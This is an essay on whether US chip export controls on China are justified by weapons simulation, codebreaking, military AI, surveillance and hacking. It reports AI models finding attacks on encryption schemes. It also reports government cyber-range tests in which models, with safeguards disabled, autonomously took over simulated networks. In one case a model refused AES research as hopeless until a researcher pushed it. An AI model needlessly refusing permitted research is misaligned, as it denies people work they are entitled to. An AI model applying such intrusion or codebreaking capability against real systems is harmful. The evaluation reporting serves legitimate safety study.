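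After the Cold War, the problem was more often the steady improvement of ordinary computers than a single famous machine. From 1996, a seller needed a licence to export computers above 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of TPP) to civilian buyers in countries such as China or Russia. The limit was 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on weapons of mass destruction. In autumn 1996, a Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, obtained four Silicon Graphics machines without a licence. By 1999, Apple was advertising a desktop computer as one the US government classed as a weapon. By 2002, the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

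*Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, proposed three conditions for export controls on high-performance computers. First, there must be a use that is important to national security and that people can't carry out, or can carry out only badly, without a powerful computer. Second, a country of concern must have the other skills and resources to pursue that use. Third, it must be possible to keep such computers away from that country.

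Let *R* be the computing that the use requires and *L* the most that the buyer can get whatever the United States does, from its own factories, from other countries, by smuggling, or by linking many small machines. A control can prevent the use only if

*L < R*

and the government should set its limit somewhere between the two. *R* for a given calculation stays the same or falls as methods improve, while *L* rises almost every year, so a justified control normally expires. A government can extend it by finding a more demanding use that also matters, or by slowing the growth of *L*.

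### From Intel's processors to Phytium

The 2015 case is a fair one for applying the test. China's National University of Defense Technology had built Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, with Intel processors, and planned to double its computing power by adding more. American officials refused Intel a licence to supply them. In February 2015 they also put the university and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List over suspected work on nuclear explosives.

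Sixteen months later another Chinese centre unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China. It ran the standard benchmark at 93 quadrillion operations a second, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. Its designers had begun work years before the ban, so the ban can't have caused it. The university finished its upgrade with accelerator chips of its own. The refusal probably delayed that upgrade and made it more expensive, but *L* was already close to *R* or above it.

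The United States then turned to the companies that designed China's supercomputers and chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, five of the organisations it listed in 2019 had military ties and were involved in exascale computing, which uses machines that do at least a quintillion operations a second. The bureau listed seven more in April 2021 for supporting China's military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction. One was Phytium, a chip designer in Tianjin. The *Washington Post* had just reported that a supercomputer at China's main aerodynamics research centre, which works on hypersonic missiles, ran on Phytium chips. Phytium had designed them with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan.

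This was a better target than Intel's sales, because few factories outside Taiwan and South Korea could make such chips. TSMC stopped taking Phytium's orders. But by the end of that year, Chinese researchers had published work done on a new Sunway machine, which again used Chinese processors and ran at roughly exascale speed. Observers believed that China had a second exascale system. Both had been in development for years, so the listing came too late to affect them much.

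### The test applied to present chips

For a basic warhead the test fails by a factor of thousands, since *R* is the power of a 1980s supercomputer and *L* includes every laptop in China. For detailed three-dimensional simulations, *R* may be several thousand H200s, but China's own exascale machines can probably do that work. American chips would allow more runs and finer grids, and would use less electricity. Denying China these gains has some benefit. To judge how far to trust an untested change, designers repeat a simulation thousands of times with slightly different assumptions. A laboratory short of computing would do fewer repeats and have less confidence in the design, but it would still be able to build a bomb.

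In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. But warhead numbers depend mostly on plutonium, enriched uranium and missiles, so China could double its stockpile by making more copies of warheads it has already tested.

A weapons laboratory is also the hardest customer to deprive by making chips scarce. If a country can get only a tenth of the chips it wants, officials will give them to the most important users first, and start-ups and universities will go without. Nuclear weapons designers would be among the first to get chips. They also need few enough to buy them quietly. In January 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons and has been on the US blacklist since 1997, had obtained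 Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. Some came from resellers on the open market.

Current policy on H200s is stronger evidence that the US government does not consider simulation a strong reason to keep chips from the whole of China. If only one in twenty of the nearly 900,000 AI chips approved for China were an H200, and all of those H200s arrived, their combined 64-bit speed would be about that of El Capitan. The November 2026 rule also lets a foreign data centre rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H200s before its chip supplier needs a licence. Those chips would have nearly the peak 64-bit speed of Tianhe-2, whose upgrade the United States blocked in 2015. However, existing bans on military use cover the approved shipments, and a sensible weapons designer would not run secret codes on a rented machine abroad.

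The best reply in defense of the controls is that the United States can influence *L*. The controls on chipmaking machines may keep it lower in 2035 than it would otherwise be. This supports those controls and the action against Phytium. It is a weaker reason to withhold finished AI chips, because China can already do the calculations that matter most for weapons, and those calculations don't become more demanding as chips improve.

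### Trying every key

Most encryption of stored files and internet traffic uses a secret key, a string of random bits that both sides share. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense. If the key has *k* bits, the attacker has *n* chips, and each chip tests *r* keys a second, the search takes on average

*T = 2^(k−1) / (n × r)*

Suppose an attacker has 100 million chips, far more than the United States has approved for China, and each tests a trillion keys a second, a generous assumption for any present chip. Finding a 128-bit key would take 1.7 × 10³⁸ tests on average. At 10²⁰ tests a second, the search would last 1.7 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or 54 billion years, about four times the age of the universe. An export control that took away 99 per cent of the chips would raise this to 5.4 trillion years, which would add no practical security.

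Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, so a designer can offset any plausible growth in computing power by making the key slightly longer. A single chip at the same speed would take about ten hours to break a 56-bit key from the old US Data Encryption Standard. Brute force also works against short passwords that people choose themselves, because they are much easier to guess than random keys, but attackers can guess those passwords with a few gaming cards.

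### Factoring, where more chips do help

RSA, a system that people use to exchange keys and sign documents, relies on a problem with more structure. The owner of an RSA key picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N*. Anyone can use *N* to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows *p* and *q* can decrypt it. The best public method for recovering the primes on ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, looks for many numerical relations that involve only small primes and then combines them to split *N*. Its running time grows roughly as

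exp[1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)]

The time needed to factor an RSA key rises much more slowly with key size than the time for a brute-force search, so computing power matters over a wider range of key sizes. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, with computation that would have taken a single ordinary processor core 2,700 years, according to SciTechDaily.

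Two more factoring records were set in September 2026. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that on 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at an AI company, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 online. RSA-260 has 862 bits, which Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, equates to a secret key of about 74 bits. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can multiply them to check the result. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to about 1,100 GPUs, which were otherwise idle according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

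RSA-896 is about seven times as hard to factor as RSA-250 by the formula above, so factoring it with the methods of 2020 would have taken around 18,000 core-years. Each of Weis's GPUs did the work of about 600 cores. Claude contributed programming, using mathematics that was already known.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a larger stock of chips would help. A 1,024-bit key, which some old equipment still uses, is about 30 times as hard to break as RSA-896 and would take 900 GPU-years. An agency with 1,000 GPUs could break one in about eleven months, and an agency with 10,000 in about a month. An export control that kept the second agency at 1,000 chips would protect many of the keys still in use.

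The usual minimum for an RSA key today is 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the problem, estimates that factoring such a key is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard as factoring RSA-896. If RSA-896 takes 30 GPU-years, a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion, or a million years on a million GPUs. These figures are extrapolations from a formula that leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, but even if they are ten times too high, a million GPUs would still need about 100,000 years.

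Factoring also doesn't need the most tightly controlled chips. In its developers' own tests, Paderborn University's factoring program *cuda-mpqs* factored a small challenge number of 100 digits in 51 seconds on an H100 and 85 seconds on a gaming card, the RTX 5070 Ti. The card's TPP is well below the American threshold, so Chinese shops can sell it without a US licence. Large numbers also need fast connections between machines for the last stage, where data-centre chips have a bigger advantage. But an agency without H100s could still do most of the work on gaming cards.

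### The model as codebreaker

Codebreakers have usually gained more from a new idea than from faster machines. SIKE, a candidate for the next generation of encryption standards, had survived years of review when two mathematicians found a way to break it in 2022 with about an hour of computing on a single processor core. In 2026 AI models began to produce such ideas.

The best documented case is HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering because it was supposed to resist quantum computers. Its security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview looked for a better attack by reading the literature, running experiments and exchanging messages. The crucial idea was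 to exploit a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. One copy rejected the idea too early, and another found out how to make it work. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattices and gave mostly organisational advice.

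The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. An attacker using the old method would have needed 67 million times as many chips to get the same speedup. The new method recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server with 96 ordinary processor cores, according to TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours*. Larger HAWK keys remained impractical to recover, and nobody had put the scheme into use, but its designers withdrew it the next day.

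The model needed little hardware for this. If $100,000 had all been spent on chips rented at $3 an hour, it would have paid for less than four chip-years, about an eighth of what Weis used for RSA-896. The expensive part was training the model, which Anthropic had already done.

The same model made less progress against AES, the standard method for secret-key encryption. It sped up the best attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling by a factor of 200 to 800. Anthropic calls this attack completely impractical because it assumes that the victim encrypts 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Full AES with a 128-bit key is still far beyond what anyone's chips can break.

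### December 2026: weaknesses in codes now in use

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting encryption in use today. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", although the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to new encryption methods. Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Neither company has published its methods.

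Outsiders have had to guess which systems are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the official guidance that the 256-bit elliptic curves that secure much of the web are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. An elliptic curve system hides a secret number in the coordinates of a point on a curve, and the best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. He also thinks the new attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware. If he is right, whether chip controls matter depends on how many steps the attack takes. The table assumes a chip does ten billion steps a second.

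| Steps to recover one key | Chip-years | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁰ | 3.7 | 32 hours | 2 minutes |
| 2⁷⁰ | 3,700 | 3.7 years | 33 hours |
| 2⁸⁰ | 3.8 million | 3,800 years | 3.8 years |
| 2⁹⁰ | 3.9 billion | 3.9 million years | 3,900 years |

A large national stock of chips would determine who can read the messages only if the attack takes around 2⁷⁰ to 2⁸⁰ steps. Anyone who learns the attack can use it if it takes 2⁶⁰ steps, and nobody can if it takes 2⁹⁰. Nobody outside a small circle knows the real figure, but an attack in the 2⁷⁰ to 2⁸⁰ range is quite possible. In September, *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) described such an attack on a simplified form of RSA. The attack was within reach of a state's computers but not yet very practical.

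Even then, chip controls would be a stopgap. The lasting remedy is to change the encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish making that change to their own systems in the first half of 2027. The replacement standards also rest on lattice problems, and Anthropic's models have found a new attack on problems of that type. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, says that the attack needs a large quantum computer and that, against the actual standards, it takes far more work than older attacks that are already infeasible.

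Changing the encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic to read later, and a shortage of chips could still keep those messages secret for some years.

### Restricting chips or restricting models

Codebreaking has therefore become mainly a reason to worry about frontier models. Finding the HAWK attack took an excellent model and a few chip-years, and using it took one server. A control on raw computing power would have stopped neither, but one that kept a rival from training such a model might have delayed the discovery.

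Chip controls don't affect a rival that would use an American model. Its access depends on whom the company serves and what the model will help with. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their safeguards so that their models won't help develop attacks on widely used encryption. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the company's own researchers to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography.

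Chips matter where the rival trains its own model. This argument doesn't assume AGI, and it would still hold if AI stopped improving this month, because models already found weaknesses in encryption in 2026. But export controls only delay a rival. A year's delay before a Chinese laboratory finds the same weaknesses is very useful if banks and ministries replace their encryption in that year, and much less useful if they don't. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

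The delay may also be shorter than the gap between the models, because Chinese mathematicians now know that a weakness exists, and Valsorda and others have said publicly where to look. In the AES experiment, Claude at first refused to try on the grounds that progress was impossible, and the researcher had to push it to look for new ideas. Since the December announcements, people working on elliptic curves no longer need that encouragement.

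### How much control these uses justify

Weapons simulation justifies refusing chips and computers to nuclear and missile laboratories, to the centres that run simulations for them, and to any Chinese supercomputer above a high limit on 64-bit performance. These controls cost American companies little, so even a few months' delay or a less certain weapon design may be enough to justify them. Weapons simulation also gives some support to denying chipmaking services to companies such as Phytium. Military-civil fusion is a reason to distrust a buyer's promises, but it doesn't make weapons simulation a good reason for the wider ban. A laboratory that needs a few thousand chips and has first claim on supply would get them under any country-wide control short of a nearly complete one, and if it didn't, it could use Chinese machines. *N(s)* for simulation therefore rises quickly with the first,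 narrow controls and then stays almost flat, while *C(s)* keeps rising.

Codebreaking by raw computing adds very little to the case for chip export controls. With public methods, chips are useless against a 128-bit key or 2,048-bit RSA, and they help mainly against keys that their owners should have replaced years ago. Unpublished attacks could change this for recorded traffic, so an official who knows the details might reasonably want to withhold large clusters for a few years.

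Someone who cared only about these uses would write a rule much like the 2015 blacklisting, with a limit on 64-bit speed and tight restrictions on named users. They would see no reason to block the sale of a B300 to a Chinese online shop unless they also expected the shop's owner to train a model that could do what Claude did to HAWK.

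## Military, surveillance and cyber uses of present-day AI

Unlike weapons simulation, sorting drone footage, matching faces and, increasingly, hacking depend on AI models. Often one organisation trains the model on tens of thousands of chips and another runs it on one or two. The test under the old supercomputer controls was whether a buyer could get enough computing for the intended use. For these uses, the test therefore applies separately to the organisation that trains the model and the one that runs it.

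### What China's armed forces have asked for

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for proposal, which invite companies to bid for contracts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected these requests for years. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese text, and concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

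One PLA unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, to find American ships and submarines, to aim at satellites, or to make and detect deepfakes. Many requests were for decision-support software, which gathers reports from many sources and suggests what a commander should do. Most armies want such software, but Probasco and colleagues think it appeals especially to the PLA, which has doubts about the judgement of its own officers.

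Most of the contracts were small, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, which suggests the army was experimenting. The requests show what it wanted, but the researchers could not tell whether suppliers delivered it or whether it worked. They also did not count requests by type, because many were vague or mixed several tasks. Their definition of "AI-related" was broad enough to include data labelling and virtual reality.

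The notices also probably over-represent small experiments, because the PLA published them largely to attract companies that had never worked for it. A secret military data centre with 20,000 chips would not appear in them. Outsiders can't easily check the researchers' readings, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite them individually.

### The chips they named

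The *Wish List* study left most requests for semiconductors to later work. Two of its authors, McFaul and Bresnick, returned to the subject in April 2026. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they write that hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 sought advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which need a licence, to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. It planned to use the Chinese language models DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. In July 2025 another buyer wanted a server with H20s. A year earlier, a unit had tried to rent ten million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100s or A100s.

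Sixteen chips are plenty for the laboratory's plans. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so two 80-gigabyte H100s can just hold it. The other fourteen would let the laboratory run several copies or adapt the model to its own data. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's open Llama model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own larger model. If so, part of what the PLA laboratory wanted to run was American software that anyone could download.

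Other collections of documents show a similar pattern. The data company WireScreen reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found that more than 540 named a specific processor (*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Nearly half of those were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. An American congressional commission also concluded in November that the PLA was trying to get around the controls to develop AI-enabled weapons, while Chinese processors still lagged (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026).

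### "They don't need our chips"

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until it announced his resignation in November 2026, considered the worry about the PLA overblown. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons, and that China doesn't need them to build up its military. In The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that the PLA's requests were for far fewer. Critics of the controls often add that an army that needs so few chips will get them whatever the rules are.

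The claim about distrust is the weakest. Many PLA requests require Chinese technology, and Beijing has been pushing its companies to use it too. But Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, found that American processors were often disguised in procurement records as part of server systems described as domestic. Buyers who distrusted American chips would be unlikely to go to that trouble to get them.

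Rizzo was right about the numbers, but his comparison is misleading. In 2020, before the country-wide controls, CSET's *Silicon Twist* found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips among 66,000 purchase records of military units and state-owned defence companies. A company needs 100,000 chips to train a frontier model or to serve many millions of customers. A laboratory that has downloaded DeepSeek does neither, so it needs far fewer, and one would expect small orders from an army that lets civilian companies do the training.

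Recent evidence supports the critics' claim that the PLA can get the chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on missiles and military aircraft and has been on the US blacklist since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a local reseller for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Each chip cost a little over $60,000, perhaps twice the usual American price. In January its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per server for seven months. If the school had the servers to itself around the clock, it paid roughly $1.50 per chip-hour, which is low even by American standards.

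Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that a supercomputing centre in Jinan, which the United States blacklisted in 2021, was also still getting Nvidia products this autumn. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the research group C4ADS, traces restricted chips to China through university purchases, Southeast Asian ports and a chip importer with $4.6 billion in imports. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop military access. The control therefore fails the test for an order of sixteen chips, though it may make the buyer wait and pay double.

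### How many chips a large deployment would need

Defenders of the controls rely on the fact that testing a system in one laboratory takes far fewer chips than deploying it across a whole army. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that a shortage of the best hardware may limit how widely the PLA can use its AI tools, because combining sensor feeds and running language models for many units takes a lot of inference.

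A rough estimate is possible. Suppose that 100,000 staff officers, analysts and drone controllers each have a software agent that produces 50 tokens a second, day and night, using a model with 100 billion weights. At two operations per weight for each token, an H200 slowed by its memory to a tenth of its rated speed produces about 500 tokens a second. The army then needs

100,000 × 50 / 500 = 10,000 H200s

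The Pentagon's experience suggests a number of the same order of magnitude. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used AI to find objects in drone footage. Gregory Allen recounts in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that the department's existing computers were useless for the job and that the project had to buy large numbers of GPUs. Maven's budget eventually passed $250 million a year. If it had spent all of that on H200s at $35,000 each, it would have bought about 7,000 a year.

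Ten thousand chips is more than a university could buy from a local reseller, but it is a small part of what China has. David Feith, a former US official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate in June that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). That puts the total at about two million, of which 10,000 would be 0.5 per cent. An army can't run secret intelligence on a public cloud, and it would want spare sites in case an enemy bombed some. Even if that multiplied the requirement by ten, it would be 5 per cent of China's total.

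A government that gives its army first claim on computing power can set aside 5 per cent of the country's supply, as it could for a weapons laboratory. The reply about inference is correct, but it supports the controls only if the PLA's demand grows well beyond this estimate or China's total supply falls sharply.

Some military AI hardly needs advanced chips, and Bresnick concedes that this is often true of computer vision. Training a classic image-recognition network on a million photographs takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H200 can perform in two hours. A drone can then run the trained network on a small chip that falls far below any export threshold. Swarms of cheap drones that recognise tanks, one of the most frightening near-term uses of AI, are therefore among the uses that controls on data-centre chips affect least.

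### Military-civil fusion and the borrowed model

The second reply to Huang is that nobody can tell military buyers from civilian ones. BIS relied on this argument in 2022 when it cited military-civil fusion. Xi Jinping had made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, partly because China's big state-owned arms makers had been slow with software. CSET's *Letter from the Director* describes the PLA buying AI from both these companies and newer vendors.

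The two H200s in Xi'an show how hard it is for an exporter to know how its chips will be used. The recorded buyer was the university's management school, which may have wanted them for economic forecasting or may have passed them to missile researchers at the university. Nvidia did not make the sale and has no way to find out. Allen adds that American companies obeyed the earlier ban on sales to military users, but that resellers inside China supplied the military anyway.

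Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American specialists on the Chinese military, argued in 2021 that officials in Washington overstated how far military-civil fusion had got, and that much of it was an aspiration to copy the closeness between the Pentagon and American industry. As an example of that closeness, General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, promoted the project at an Nvidia conference. Doubt about end users isn't enough to justify banning chip sales to every Chinese buyer, because the same doubt applies to nearly any useful product, and most Chinese buyers of AI chips do use them for commercial purposes such as online retail and chatbots. The case for a ban also needs evidence that the military gains considerably from civilian sales.

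Language models are better evidence of this than missing servers are. PLA units request DeepSeek by name. One request from August 2025 was for translation, document writing and the analysis of flight paths, and others were for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda. DeepSeek trained its models on American chips, and AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that 100 of 103 models by Chinese developers in 2024 used American hardware. McFaul and Bresnick infer that if the controls slow Chinese companies, they also slow the PLA.

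This argument is much stronger than the one about the PLA's own chip orders, because training a model takes far more chips than using it. The objection that the PLA needs only a few chips fails for the same reason. The PLA can manage with sixteen H100s because a company with many thousands trained the model. The argument hardly depends on China's policy of military-civil fusion, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the PLA could use them even if the company didn't want to work with it.

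Export controls can't take back a model that the PLA has already downloaded. If today's models are good enough to translate intercepted messages and draft reports, the PLA will keep that benefit, and refusing to sell H200 chips in 2027 would affect only later models. The value of the control depends on how much better those models will be at military work. One can expect some improvement without expecting AGI. If AI stopped improving this month, the control would only deny the PLA whatever American models can do today that Chinese models can't.

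### Watching people

Feith also told the Senate he fears that AI would give a police state "personalized state power," the ability to follow particular people through their voices, faces, purchases and friends. BIS gave surveillance as a reason for the controls from the start, so the same questions about numbers apply to it.

In AI video surveillance, one network locates faces, bodies and number plates in each frame. A second converts each face into a list of a few hundred numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The computer then compares the new list with the one stored for each person in its database. With 512 numbers per face, comparing one face with 1.4 billion others takes about 1.4 trillion operations, which would take an H200 little more than a thousandth of a second at its rated speed. Gait recognition uses a similar method to identify people by how they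 walk when their faces are hidden.

Most of the computation goes into scanning video frames for faces. If a frame takes 100 billion operations and the system checks five frames a second from each camera, one H200 running at 30 per cent of its rated speed can handle about 600 cameras. A city with 100,000 cameras would need about 170 H200s, or around a thousand RTX 5070 Ti gaming cards, which don't require an export licence. Scanning the video from 500 million cameras this way would take more than 800,000 H200s, but newer cameras contain a chip that finds the faces and sends on only those.

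Monitoring text takes even less computing power. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, once reported that its users sent 45 billion messages a day. If each message had 50 tokens, about 900 H200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could read every one with a small model of 7 billion weights. A censor who first filtered out obviously harmless messages would need far fewer chips.

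Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for systems that recognise faces, gaits and vehicles, and for tools that recover deleted data from phones or detect people who use software to reach foreign websites. One buyer wanted to score people by the risky sites they had registered on, such as gambling or loan sites that might expose them to blackmail. It wasn't clear whether these people were PLA staff or members of the public.

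In the best-known case involving chips, the *New York Times* reported in 2020 that a computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, used Intel and Nvidia chips to analyse surveillance footage. Both companies said they had been unaware of any misuse. The United States had already blacklisted several of China's largest surveillance companies in October 2019, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime. The worst of the mass detentions in Xinjiang came before that, and three years or more before the first country-wide chip rule, so the police did not need chips as advanced as the H100 to carry them out.

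Chip controls can therefore do little against face recognition or censorship. They might limit a more ambitious kind of surveillance, in which a language model processes everything about a person to infer what they may be planning. Present models can do this to some extent. A model with 100 billion weights, processing 10,000 tokens a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people, would need about 80,000 H200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. China could spare that many if it cared enough. At a million tokens per person per day, the model would need eight million H200s, several times China's total computing power.

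A shortage of chips may protect ordinary citizens from very close AI surveillance, but it won't protect dissidents. A police state would need only about 6,000 H200s to use a million tokens a day on each of a million suspects, and those are the people it most wants to watch.

A government can also refuse some sales to avoid contributing to human rights abuses, even if the buyers could get chips elsewhere and the abuses would continue. The United States could reasonably bar sales to the Xinjiang police and the companies that equip them for this reason, and it would give up little by doing so. It is harder to justify barring sales to a hospital in Shanghai on the same grounds.

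### What AI models can now do to a network

Hacking has changed more in the past year than either of these uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no model had completed before.

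Those networks were small and weakly defended, and their designers had planted vulnerabilities in them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had no human help. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

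The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and no security team was watching the network. The testers also mistakenly gave the models more access at the start than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but rightly warns that a user of the public version could not simply use it to break into a real company's network.

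For chip controls, however, it is right to test the model without safeguards, because a Chinese agency with its own model of this quality would remove any that got in its way. The absence of defenders in the test is a more serious limitation, since a good security team might notice an intruder within minutes.

A second evaluator, Irregular, found a smaller but still steep improvement on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the second-hardest group of challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On the easiest group, the rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, which Irregular calls "Elite".

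The PLA wants this ability too. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui requested a cyber operations training system that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick could not tell whether anyone built it.

Hacking is a border case in whether chip controls depend on beliefs about AGI. The harm is already here, so taking it seriously requires no forecast. But it comes from the same models in which people who expect AGI want to keep a lead. Limiting how much computing a rival can use for training, the measure those people would choose, would also slow the hacking threat. Someone who dismisses the idea of superintelligence may therefore support a similar policy because of how well a model hacked a simulated company network in a test.

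### Whether the limit is on attacks or on training

Whether that policy works depends on where the chips are needed. If all of the $168 had paid for chips at $3 an hour, it would have bought 56 chip-hours, or one chip for a little over two days. The table shows how many H200s various campaigns would occupy for a year at that rate. The last two rows are based on a guess that attacking well-defended targets costs a thousand times as much.

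| Targets in a year | Cost per target | H200s in use all year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $168 | 6 |
| 10 million | $168 | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | $168,000 | 6,400 |
| 100,000 | $168,000 | 640,000 |

Spies usually target particular ministries, laboratories and telephone companies, so their campaigns resemble those in the first and third rows. China has the chips for both. Controls would limit the scale of attacks only for someone trying to break into nearly everything, or into a great many hard targets at once. This conclusion depends partly on the guess about hard targets. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* reports that AISI itself has warned against judging a model's cyber risk without considering the test's compute budget, because a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. If adding compute keeps improving the results, a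 large stock of chips would also make an attack more likely to succeed.

Training a model takes far more computing than using one in an attack. One H200 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need about 8,000 years to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. The same chip time would be enough for some 1.25 million attacks on a network like Zero Energy. The developer also needs chips for experiments and has to connect tens of thousands of chips closely in one place, which is hard to do with parts bought from little-known resellers. If export controls stop either activity, it will be training. But a country with the equivalent of two million H100s can still manage a run of this size, so controls are more likely to delay it than to prevent it.

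AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, provides some evidence on how long the delay has been. It compared two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed American models that had performed about equally well, and found a lag of four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

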